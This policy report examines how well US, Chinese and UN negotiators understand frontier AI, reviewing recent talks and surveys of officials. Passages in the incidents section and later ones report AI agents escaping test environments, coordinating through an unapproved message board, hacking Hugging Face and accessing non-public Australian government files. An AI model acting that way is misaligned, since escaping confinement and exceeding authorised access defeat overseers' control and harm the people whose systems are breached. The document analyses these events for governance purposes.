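# What government negotiators know about advanced AI, and how knowledge of its risks reaches them

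## What AI negotiators decide and what they need to know

Governments negotiate over artificial intelligence (AI) in talks with one another, at the United Nations and in their own legislatures. They bargain over who may obtain the most capable systems, what one state must tell another when a system goes wrong, and which decisions must stay with people. Negotiators are the ministers and diplomats who speak or decide for a government in these talks, and the staff who prepare them. They learn much of what they know about AI second-hand, from companies, government testers, scientists, journalists and campaigners. The awareness gap is the difference between what is on the public or official record about AI systems and what an official knows of it.

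### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese envoys held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco the previous November. Each government published its own summary. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the American side complained of misuse of AI, including by China, without saying what kind, while the Chinese side protested against US "restrictions and pressure". Nothing the article quotes from either summary concerns a particular AI system or failure.

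Later that year the two governments agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until President Donald Trump visited China on 13–15 May 2026 and the Chinese foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The two presidents had agreed to talk before their governments agreed on a subject. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, notes that the ministry gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the agenda was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of checking the brakes before setting off, which suggests a wider agenda.

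All 193 UN member states met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, alongside companies, researchers and civil society. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the evidence before them was the first report of a 40-member scientific panel that the UN had set up. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend any policy, saying that recommendations would politicise the evidence. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

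In September, American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations, in exchanges that Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. The UN Security Council took up AI on 23 September. Two days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, and a channel through which the two governments would alert each other to serious incidents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would qualify.

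Expectations for the next summit were higher. On 10 November Bessent told a New York audience that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November for about an hour. The only understanding on AI they are known to have reached is oral. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and no major military action left to AI alone. The Reuters account of that interview, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contains nothing on testing methods or on whether the dialogue had held the session due by November. VOA did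 not find the military understanding in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese version is broader and vaguer. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

Trump told Fox News that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA quoted him in the same period as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are compatible if he meant national rules, but he did not say so. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The presidents are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

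### Frontier systems, evaluations and incidents

The talks turn on a few technical terms that negotiators use more often than they define.

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, defines the term as the most advanced models currently available. Because newer models keep replacing these, a clause that lists today's models by name will be out of date within a year. Many frontier systems now also run as agents, which carry out long chains of actions on computers instead of only answering questions.

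A model evaluation is a test of what a system can do or how it behaves. Testers might give a model a copy of a computer network and count how often it breaks in, or give it a task with clear limits and watch whether it stays within them. The result applies to that version of the model, with the tools and safeguards it had during the test. A weak result may only mean that the testers did not get the model to show what it could do. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from five companies before release. An executive order of June 2026 separately invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before launch. Tanner and colleagues observe that the order sets no evaluative purpose for this period beyond deciding whether the model falls under the framework. An official who hears that Washington "has access" to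 new models before release therefore learns little about whether anyone tests them in that time.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its operators had authorised. In July 2026, a swarm of agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of their test environments, coordinated through a message board nobody had approved, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website and reached non-public files. As far as published accounts show, no criminal or hostile state directed either intrusion. Governments have no common definition of such events. In September, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, asked the Security Council for one and for a shared reporting system, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance,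 global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

### What a negotiator has to know

In May, Bessent's aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. To decide which models such a rule should cover, negotiators need to know **what systems can do now**, including how well they find security holes, how much they would help an amateur with a pathogen, and whether models that anyone can download already do the same. The answer changes quickly. The UN panel estimated that agents' capacity for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, so if negotiators had set a threshold in Beijing in May, it would have been about one doubling out of date by Shenzhen. The term "non-state actor" also covers companies such as Hugging Face, as well as terrorists. Hugging Face's co-founder told the Security Council that the company had used a Chinese model to fight off the July attack because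 comparable American tools were more restricted.

For the incident channel, negotiators must decide which events one government has to report to the other, so they need to know **how systems have failed**. Someone who thinks of AI risk as misuse, the word in the American summary of 2024, will draft a duty to report attacks that people carry out with AI. The Hugging Face intrusion could fall outside that duty, since the agents were supposed to be confined to a test. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whom aisafetychina cites, describes the danger that the government on the receiving end mistakes a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A negotiator who has never heard of a system acting outside its instructions has no reason to plan for that mistake. Negotiators also need to know how long disclosure can take. The Australian intrusion happened in June, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese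 told reporters about it on 23 September.

If each side promises, under the Shenzhen understanding, that a human will take part in every major military decision, its ability to detect a breach by the other depends on **what can be verified about another party's systems**. For this promise, the prospects look discouraging. An inspector who examined a weapon could perhaps establish that it has a button for a human to press. Whether the officer who pressed it had weighed the decision or merely followed the machine would probably be harder to establish. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders may come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. A commander who did so would still be complying with the letter of what Bessent described.

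Model evaluations could be easier to check across borders, though only if states exchange results or let outsiders repeat the tests. Bessent spoke of exchanging best practices, but a government can teach its rival how to run a test without disclosing how its own companies' models scored. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours reciprocal exchange on evaluation methods and incident reports, but warns that China would not accept a passive role in review frameworks that Washington alone had defined. Until states share results or allow outside testing, their statements about each other's systems rest on intelligence and guesswork. Examples include Trump's claim in September that the United States leads China "by a lot" and Bessent's claim that China's own chips are probably many years behind.

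### Four states that look alike from outside

Loss of control is the situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A minister who says nothing about it may not know about it, but there are three other possible explanations, and they call for different responses.

The minister may never have heard of the risk, and public speeches are a poor guide to whether they have. According to a UN count cited by the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The 66 speakers who left it out may have known nothing about frontier AI, or they may have had a war or a debt crisis to talk about. A mention is also weak evidence that the speaker knew of the risk, because a speech about AI in schools counts the same as one about AI agents that escape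 from a test.

Outdated knowledge is harder to spot, because the official can talk fluently. Someone whose picture of AI dates from the Geneva talks of May 2024 knows about chatbots, deepfakes and surveillance, which all remain real concerns. But if the UN panel's doubling time held over the two years to the Beijing summit, agents' capacity for software tasks grew between 11-fold and 64-fold. Asking such an official for the most recent incident they can describe might reveal that their knowledge is out of date, which asking whether AI can be dangerous will not.

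An official may also know of a risk and disagree about how serious it is, or about what to do. The United States did so on 23 September 2026, at the Security Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems. Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports that the Council had discussed AI more generally in 2023 and 2024. Bengio and the heads of three AI companies briefed the members, and two of those executives warned of losing control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (quoted in Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be...*).

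Kratsios argued that national legislatures answer to their own people and that a global regulator would not. He added that the United States was already acting. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* lists his examples, including work with frontier companies on testing new models and clearinghouses for security flaws. He also used the awareness gap to argue against global regulation. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told the Council, as The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports, and he urged it to help states build capacity at home instead.

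The British and French foreign ministers heard the same briefing and drew the opposite conclusion. Ed Miliband said that the company heads were right and that Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Jean-Noël Barrot compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for closer cooperation and for equal weight on development and security. These governments disagree with Washington about whether national testing and law can contain a system whose failures affect other countries. The Australian case, which became public that same day, counts against the American view, since the agent came from an American company and the files belonged to the Australian government. The White House conceded part of the point within the week when it agreed to the incident channel with Beijing, though that agreement is with one rival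 and not with a global body.

The American position is clear, but how much knowledge lay behind it is less certain. Kratsios's speech shows that his office had followed the debate over evaluations and control. Trump's address to the General Assembly a day earlier is weaker evidence of knowledge. He dismissed predictions that AI would "kill us all" and that robots would attack people, so he had met the warnings in their most popular form. But he may have rejected them without knowing the best evidence for them, and the speech does not show whether he knew how the agents had got into Hugging Face.

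The remaining state, and the most ordinary, is low priority. Before the Global Dialogue in July, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. That ranking can be rational for a country with few data centres and engineers. But some governments may not have seen the safety evidence, so the ranking does not show that they weighed it and set it aside.

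The two governments had other priorities at the Shenzhen meeting. In his opening remarks, Trump spoke about the Strait of Hormuz, Iran, the trade balance and American farmers. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might prefer to start with something easy. A better briefing on frontier AI would not change that preference much, but it could help a minister who has never heard of the risk or has learned nothing new about it since 2024.

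## What surveys show about officials' knowledge of AI

No published survey seems to have covered what serving AI negotiators know about frontier systems. Researchers have questioned people in related jobs: national-security officials in the United States, members of a foreign-policy association, policy professionals in America and Europe, and a few dozen diplomats. Most gave their opinion of AI, and some rated how well their colleagues understand it, but very few were asked factual questions. The surveys suggest that specialists in and around government think senior officials lack technical expertise, though nobody has measured how much they lack.

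### 111 national-security practitioners

The most detailed evidence comes from an American survey of 111 current and former officials, military officers and outside specialists, which the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Two of its four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and was IST's partner in it. It also campaigns on AI, and its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

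IST recruited respondents through professional networks and then asked them to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations, and just under a third of the people invited finished the survey. The survey had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and IST offered $150 for completing it. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have felt some pressure to sound responsible.

The 111 respondents were senior, and 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those who had, 47% had served in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes survey co-author Bridget Williams as saying that many respondents still serve and that her institute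 had struggled to reach such people before. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not give separate results for serving and former officials.

They were also probably better informed about AI than most officials, and the sample did not include ministers who had never heard of loss of control over AI. Some 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on the risks or opportunities of AI as part of their job.

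IST asked respondents how likely it was that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. But few respondents shared the median view, since the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, with clusters towards both ends. Respondents were also evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with human-level ability in all domains: 39% were confident that they would and 39% were sceptical.

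The practitioners thought a catastrophe much less likely than a loss of control. IST defined a catastrophe as an AI-caused event that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Of the respondents, 26% gave it a chance of at least 10%, while most chose a lower range, typically from 1% to just under 5%. Many must therefore think people could lose control of an AI system without mass deaths. They may also have pictured different events when asked about loss of control, from an agent that slips out of a test for a weekend to a system that nobody can ever shut down.

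The result that drew most attention was that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. IST compared each person's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe with the highest chance they thought society should tolerate in exchange for leadership in AI. Only 56 people gave a usable answer to both questions. Of these, 45% placed the risk in a higher range than their own limit, 16% in the same range and 39% in a lower one. The 61% therefore represents 34 people, fewer than a third of the full sample. Of those who answered the question about the limit, 24% said they were too uncertain to name one, so the comparison excludes them.

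IST's publicity reported these figures less accurately than the full report did. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), says that 33% of respondents "expected" AI to escape human control within ten years. A reader would conclude that the other two thirds did not expect it, but the 33% in the full report is the median probability. The release also gives the 61% without mentioning that it covers only 56 people. It says that 93% of the cybersecurity respondents favoured mandatory regulations. In the full report, 93% favoured some kind of standard, and only 26% chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. Mauro records that the lead author, speaking at the launch event, called respondents very confident that AI would operate outside human control, which a median of 33% does not support. Busy officials are more likely to see the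 release than the 90-page report, and those who relied on it would hold several wrong beliefs about the survey.

The survey of American practitioners closed just before the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents became public, so the estimates don't reflect their reactions to it. The lead author said in the release that the summer's incidents would surely have influenced the results.

### What the practitioners wrote about senior officials

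IST also invited written comments on the biggest gap in how the national-security community understands AI. Respondents complained most often about speed. They said the establishment believes it has time to plan when it does not, and one suggested that its knowledge is outdated: "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

Many respondents wrote about expertise. One cited a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials", and others connected this to the companies that sell AI to the government. An agency without enough technical staff cannot test a system itself, so it has to accept the vendor's description, and the vendor has an interest in making the product look good. Respondents blamed this on years of under-investment in testing and the lack of any reliable way for the government to compare the newest models. One thought the policy community was poorly equipped to tell "promotional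 hype from technical reality", and another feared that companies would use this ignorance to shape policy for profit.

The practitioners disagreed about whether AI is overestimated or underestimated. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise the comments as near-universal agreement that the community underestimates the pace of progress, but they also report that some respondents thought leaders overestimate current systems and underestimate how hard it is to build them into military equipment. One respondent thought leaders had paid too much attention to risk. Some of these complaints are compatible, since the same official could overestimate current systems and underestimate how much they will improve within a year.

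The comments are limited evidence. IST appears to have asked people to name the most significant gap, which presumes that there is one. The written questions were optional, and for most themes Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write "many" or "several" instead of giving a count. They used a language model to help find the themes and then read the answers themselves. The respondents were also specialists judging non-specialists, and specialists in other fields, such as accounting, would probably make similar complaints about senior officials.

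On the other hand, these specialists had watched decisions up close, and some had made them. The sample included former under secretaries, senior directors of the National Security Council and retired generals, so the complaint about senior officials does not come only from junior staff. But it fits the rest of the survey only loosely. When IST asked respondents to choose the most significant gaps in the country's defences against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response, 48% legal and regulatory frameworks and 38% coordination between government and companies. If technical expertise was an option, no more than 38% chose it.

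Of all respondents, 87% agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from openly available data, but only 6% ranked this among the three greatest threats to national security. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a lack of technical expertise may partly explain the mismatch. That is possible, but someone who understands this capability well could still worry more about other threats, such as biological weapons.

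### How officials rate their own knowledge

Some researchers have asked people about their own understanding instead of their colleagues'. In an early example, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, before and after ChatGPT made AI widely discussed. Many felt underprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Between the two surveys, support for regulation among Republican officials grew to a majority, so attitudes can evidently shift within a year among people who do not feel well informed. However, local officials do not negotiate with China, and the AI they had in mind in 2023 is now several generations old.

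The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American membership organisation and think tank, surveyed a group closer to diplomacy. It emailed invitations to its own members and to partner institutes abroad. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses from 30 April to 16 June 2026, though only 237 people completed every section. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the project.

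On a scale from one to five, 39% of respondents rated their familiarity with technical developments in AI at four or five, and 27% rated it at one or two. For international relations, 73% chose four or five. These foreign-policy experts, who had chosen to answer a survey about AI, reported knowing much less about the technology than about international relations. Their answers are useful evidence because people are usually reluctant to admit that they know little.

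The score is still only a self-rating. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, labelled the ends of the scale "limited" and "deep expertise" and left respondents to decide what the points in between meant. Of the respondents, 55% used language models every day at work, and someone who drafts letters with a chatbot could easily count that as familiarity with the technology, while a machine-learning engineer who is aware of how much she hasn't read might give herself a three.

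The same difficulty affects the one study devoted to diplomats. For *Leveraging AI in Diplomacy*, Mamakou, Markantoni and Kargas (2025) emailed a questionnaire to people in diplomatic services, international organisations and policy institutes, and 39 replied. The respondents ranged from ambassadors to trainees and included consultants and advisers at a Greek think tank, so not all of them were diplomats. The results appeared at a telecommunications conference in Edinburgh in the summer of 2025.

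Mamakou and colleagues surveyed how diplomats use AI in their work. About 40% of respondents used AI tools daily, and 8% never did. The most common uses were translation and text analysis. Only four people used AI to predict risks, and three reported using cybersecurity systems. Respondents rated themselves highly on office software and web searches, and moderately on tools such as ChatGPT.

The reported questions do not cover loss of control, model evaluations or AI incidents. A diplomat could use AI every day to translate cables without knowing that an AI agent had ever broken out of a test. When asked what support they needed, 63% of respondents, which works out to about 24 people, chose training in basic AI concepts, ahead of every technical option. Another option, AI literacy courses for decision-makers, was chosen by 34%, or about 13 people. Respondents wanted the training so they could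 use AI better at work, but someone who asks for the basics is unlikely to be comfortable with a clause on pre-release testing.

According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey Finds Federal Agentic AI Trust Gap*, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and the research firm Market Connections surveyed 105 federal decision-makers in information technology and cybersecurity in April. About 58% said their agencies had deployed AI agents or were trying them out, but only 28% were highly confident that they could do so securely, and 22% said their organisation had not decided who would be accountable if an agent caused an incident. Booz Allen sells technology services to the federal government, so it benefits from a finding that agencies need help. The respondents also run computer systems rather than conduct negotiations.

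The other figure, attributed to Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, is that 17% of government leaders plan to improve their AI skills. Readers can't interpret it without the wording of the question and a description of the sample. Even a sound survey on this question would measure leaders' plans rather than their knowledge of AI. The other 83% could include leaders who see no need for AI skills, already have them, or are too busy to learn them.

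### Why opinions about risk do not measure knowledge

On 10 September 2026, a reporter asked Trump whether he was concerned about AI leading to human extinction. He said he was not, and that he worried about failing to win the AI race (Sanger and Volz, *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*). A pollster would have to record that answer as "not concerned", whether Trump didn't know the arguments for the risk or knew them and disagreed.

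Concern about AI is also a poor guide to how much officials know, since a person can be alarmed about AI without knowing much about it. Povaddo (2026), an opinion-research firm, surveyed 151 policy professionals in the United States and 150 in the European Union between 6 and 18 January, at its own expense. In the United States, 41% considered AI an existential threat to humanity, compared with 29% in the EU. Stronger regulation was supported by 92% in the United States and 70% in the EU. More than 80% of each group expected an AI-driven misinformation crisis within one or two years.

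Povaddo drew the respondents from its own panel and defined them as people who shape, influence or analyse public policy in their daily work. Its founder stressed that they were practitioners and "not activists", but the firm's description of the group includes advocates as well as lawmakers, staffers and analysts. The published results don't show whether the 41% knew more about AI than the other respondents. The Americans may have been better informed about the risks than the Europeans, or had less faith that anyone would regulate AI. Povaddo suggests that the EU's AI Act could explain the lower concern among Europeans.

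CFR's survey consists mainly of forecasts about 2035. Over 80% of respondents expected international AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent by then. They split 54 to 46 on whether dozens of actors or only two or three would be able to build frontier systems, and only 10% chose a position near the middle. Because the best-informed people in the field disagree so sharply on this question, neither answer can fairly be marked wrong in a survey of officials' knowledge.

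In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that 5% of the experts chose an optimistic answer when asked how well regulators, courts and civic institutions in different countries will have kept pace with AI by 2035. The introduction summarizes this as almost all the experts agreeing that governments are failing to keep pace, but the question was about institutions nine years ahead. It does not measure what officials know now, since an official could be fully up to date today and still work for a regulator that falls behind.

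*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a study by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, surveyed and interviewed experts on how governments might prepare for severe harms from AI, with a focus on Latin America. The survey respondents identified four main barriers: governments do not treat the matter as a priority, lack the legal authority, lack the technical knowledge, and have conflicting interests. These are again outsiders' judgements of governments, but they suggest that lack of knowledge is only one obstacle among several. A well-briefed minister would still make no progress without a legal mandate or a willing counterpart. The same experts recognised that companies hold the essential expertise but ranked them lowest of all the actors on qualities such as transparency and accountability, so officials who depend on company briefings are relying on the source these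 experts trust least.

### Sampling error and the larger problem behind it

Small surveys attract an obvious objection, which is that 39 or 111 people are too few. Statisticians can put a number on this. Suppose a researcher draws people at random from a large population and half of them answer yes. If she repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of her results would fall within a certain distance of the true share. For a sample of *n* people and a share *p*, that distance is

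1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

When *p* is one half, the expression simplifies to 0.98/√*n*. The margin is then about 16 percentage points either way for 39 people, 9 for 111, and 5 for 350. A result of 50% among 39 diplomats could therefore reflect a true share anywhere from 34% to 66% among diplomats in general. Subgroups have wider margins than the full samples they come from. The 56 people behind IST's 61% figure would have a margin of about 13 points, so the true share could be below half.

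Comparisons between groups are even less certain, because each group's estimate has its own error. If Povaddo's sample were random, the 12-point gap it found between Americans and Europeans on existential risk would have a margin of error of about 11 points. That would be just enough to conclude that a difference exists, but not that it is large.

All of this holds only if chance decided who took part. In these surveys it did not.

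| Survey | People | How they came to answer | Margin at 50%, if random | What they gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 | Professional networks and referrals | ±9 points | Forecasts, opinions, comments on colleagues |
| Brandt and Segal | 362 | Email to members and partner institutes | ±5 points | Forecasts, ratings of their own familiarity |
| Povaddo | 301 | The firm's own panel | ±6 points | Opinions |
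| Mamakou and colleagues | 39 | Emailed questionnaire | ±16 points | Reported use of AI, ratings of their own skill |

When people can choose whether to answer a survey, those who care about its subject answer more often. Suppose that 20% of all national-security officials consider loss of control a serious risk, and that these officials are three times as likely as the others to finish a long questionnaire about AI. Then 60 worried officials will finish it for every 80 unworried ones, so 43% of respondents will be worried, more than double the true share. Ten times as many respondents would cut the margin of error from 9 points to 3, but the result would still be 43%.

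The foreword to IST's report presents a sample of more than 100 as a safeguard against bias in either direction, but a larger sample reduces only random sampling error. In the more careful methods chapter, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a convenience sample that does not represent any wider population and may include too many people who already see AI as an important policy issue. They add that the results probably do not apply to other countries. Brandt and Segal likewise present their results as expert expectations and do not claim that they are statistically representative.

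Better survey methods exist, but they take a lot of work. Before surveying senior American officials for *Policymaker Report 2022*, Peterson, Powers and colleagues (2023) built a defined pool that included national-security and trade officials. A researcher with such a list knows who received the questionnaire and who didn't answer, and can check whether those who answered differ in rank or department from those who didn't. Without a list, a researcher can't tell whether the people who didn't answer knew less about AI, cared less about it or were busier.

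### Negotiators and factual questions

None of the published results reports separately on people who negotiate over AI. IST's survey comes closest, with a sample that includes senior diplomats and officials who had worked on arms control; 28% named diplomacy as an area of expertise. Some of them may well have prepared talks with China, but the published tables do not show their answers separately. In CFR's survey, about 16% of those who described their employer (roughly 37 people) worked for a national government or an international organisation, but their roles are unknown. The diplomats in Mamakou's study could work on anything from visas to trade.

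None of these surveys reports an answer from a Chinese official, so they leave out one side of any US-China negotiation. IST surveyed only people based in the United States, and Povaddo only Americans and Europeans. In CFR's survey, 84% of those who gave a location were in North America and 3%, about seven people, were in East Asia and the Pacific. Survey evidence can therefore support the claim that negotiators know too little about AI only for Americans and a few Europeans.

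None of the surveys set out to test factual knowledge either. A factual question has an answer that doesn't depend on an official's views on regulation. Examples are whether any person directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and whether a government with access to a new model must also test it.

A few of IST's questions come close to testing knowledge, because they concern what AI can do now and evidence can confirm or refute the answers. In an optional section, 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts, said which tasks AI agents could already carry out. About 92% thought agents could find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82% thought they could match human experts on specific tasks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues later treated the summer's incidents as proof that AI could hack autonomously from start to finish, so most of the 42 seem to have been right. However, they were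 specialists who had volunteered for the section, and nobody asked trade negotiators the same questions.

About one respondent in six gave forecast dates in an order that makes no sense. For each event, IST asked for the dates by which it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, which have to run from early to late. Two people gave them in exactly the reverse order, probably because they misread the labels, and 17 more got the order wrong in other ways. These mistakes concern probability rather than AI, but negotiators have to read AI forecasts in this form, and even this experienced group had trouble with it.

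The most common evidence that senior officials know too little is therefore hearsay, meaning one person's account of what another understands. Campaigners' reports of their meetings with legislators are also hearsay. Such accounts deserve some trust when they come from many well-placed people, and those from inside government agree with the modest ratings that foreign-policy experts gave themselves. But they cannot be used to estimate whether a tenth or half of negotiators are uninformed.

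### Experts who also got it wrong

In March 2025 Ben Buchanan, who had been special adviser on AI in the Biden White House, told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that he did not much like the term AGI but expected systems that would fit it within a few years, quite likely during Trump's second term. The interview was published as *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*.

Buchanan was in a position to know what the White House had discussed, and his account rules out the simplest version of the awareness gap, in which nobody in government had noticed. But it has the same weakness as the comments in IST's survey, because he was judging the knowledge of a government he had served and had an interest in a favourable verdict. He had also left office by then. A small team of advisers can follow AI closely while ministers and diplomats in the same government do not, and a change of administration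 can remove the team within a day.

IST's forecasts lend him some support. The median practitioner expected AGI-like systems by 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that these dates are close to those of professional forecasters. American officials who work on AI policy, at least, do not appear to trail outside experts.

Those experts have themselves underestimated AI progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting other subjects, gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent test results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

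If specialists who follow AI full-time did not foresee how fast it would move, a diplomat's failure to foresee it does not show particular ignorance. Several of IST's respondents had shortened their own forecasts within a few months. An official planning for 2028 therefore cannot simply ask an expert for the right date, and has reason to doubt a briefing that gives one.

Officials should still keep up with events that experts failed to predict. The specialists who doubted the gold medal in 2022 could read about it in 2025 and change their minds. Hardly anyone in May 2026 could have told Bessent that agents from an American company would break into Hugging Face in July. But the attack had been public for four months when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, and no survey has measured whether the people who prepared that meeting had read about it.

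## Who sits at the table: the split between expertise and authority

When two presidents agree that their governments should talk about AI, each government has to choose its negotiators. The procedure varies between countries but usually has the same stages. A leader or cabinet office names a lead ministry, whose officials draft a position and send it to other agencies for comment. The lead ministry then picks the delegation, and a minister or president decides any issues the delegation could not settle.

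People who test AI models can be left out at every stage of a negotiation. A foreign ministry will probably start its draft from the state of relations with the other country, and a finance ministry from trade, so the testers comment on a draft built around questions someone else chose. Seats in the meeting room go largely by rank. The hardest points go to the principals, the senior officials who can commit a government, and they may talk with only an interpreter present.

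### Geneva, May 2024

Two officials led the American side in Geneva: the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese foreign ministry put its Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs in charge, rather than its arms-control department. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator took part in supporting roles.

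Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel on AI risk. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, but met Chinese foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The summaries the two governments published afterwards, one about misuse and the other about restrictions, fit his account. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, writes that some past US-China efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances".

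Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the American team differently, saying that generalist diplomats and NSC staff ran the Geneva channel and that the technical expertise it needed was "sorely lacking". The two accounts may differ only in whom they count as technical. An NSC official with years in technology policy is technical compared with a specialist in North American affairs, but may never have run a model evaluation. Neither account lists the members of the delegations below their leaders, so an outsider cannot tell whether this explains the difference.

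The Asia Society seems to overstate its case when it also blames this staffing for the channel's collapse after the change of administration. Six months after Geneva, the same two governments, with much the same kind of staff, reached their understanding on human control of nuclear weapons. A new president can also drop his predecessor's dialogue regardless of how many engineers are involved. Geopolitechs reports that Trump's government was lukewarm about reviving the talks and that chip controls took up most of the attention.

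### The Treasury takes over

The US-China AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations in 2026, and Bessent, whom Trump had chosen to lead on trade, also led on AI. In early September, two sources told Reuters that they expected the first talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. They said Bessent's counterpart could be Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade with the United States, or Ding Xuexiang, a higher-ranking vice-premier who coordinates technology policy. Kratsios and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, might also attend, according to the report, which The Indian Express carried as *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*. A White House official denied that such a meeting was planned for mid-September.

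On 20 September the two sides held a day of trade talks in New York that also covered AI. He Lifeng, the trade official, led for China rather than the official who coordinates technology. Li Chenggang, China's top trade negotiator, came with him, and Bessent brought the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* reports that the session lasted about eight hours and that Bessent and He also spoke one-on-one. Xinhua mentioned AI in a single sentence at the end of its report. None of these accounts places Kratsios or Yin in the room or mentions anyone who evaluates models. Specialists may still have taken part without being reported, since the press tends to name only principals and a working group was due to continue the next day.

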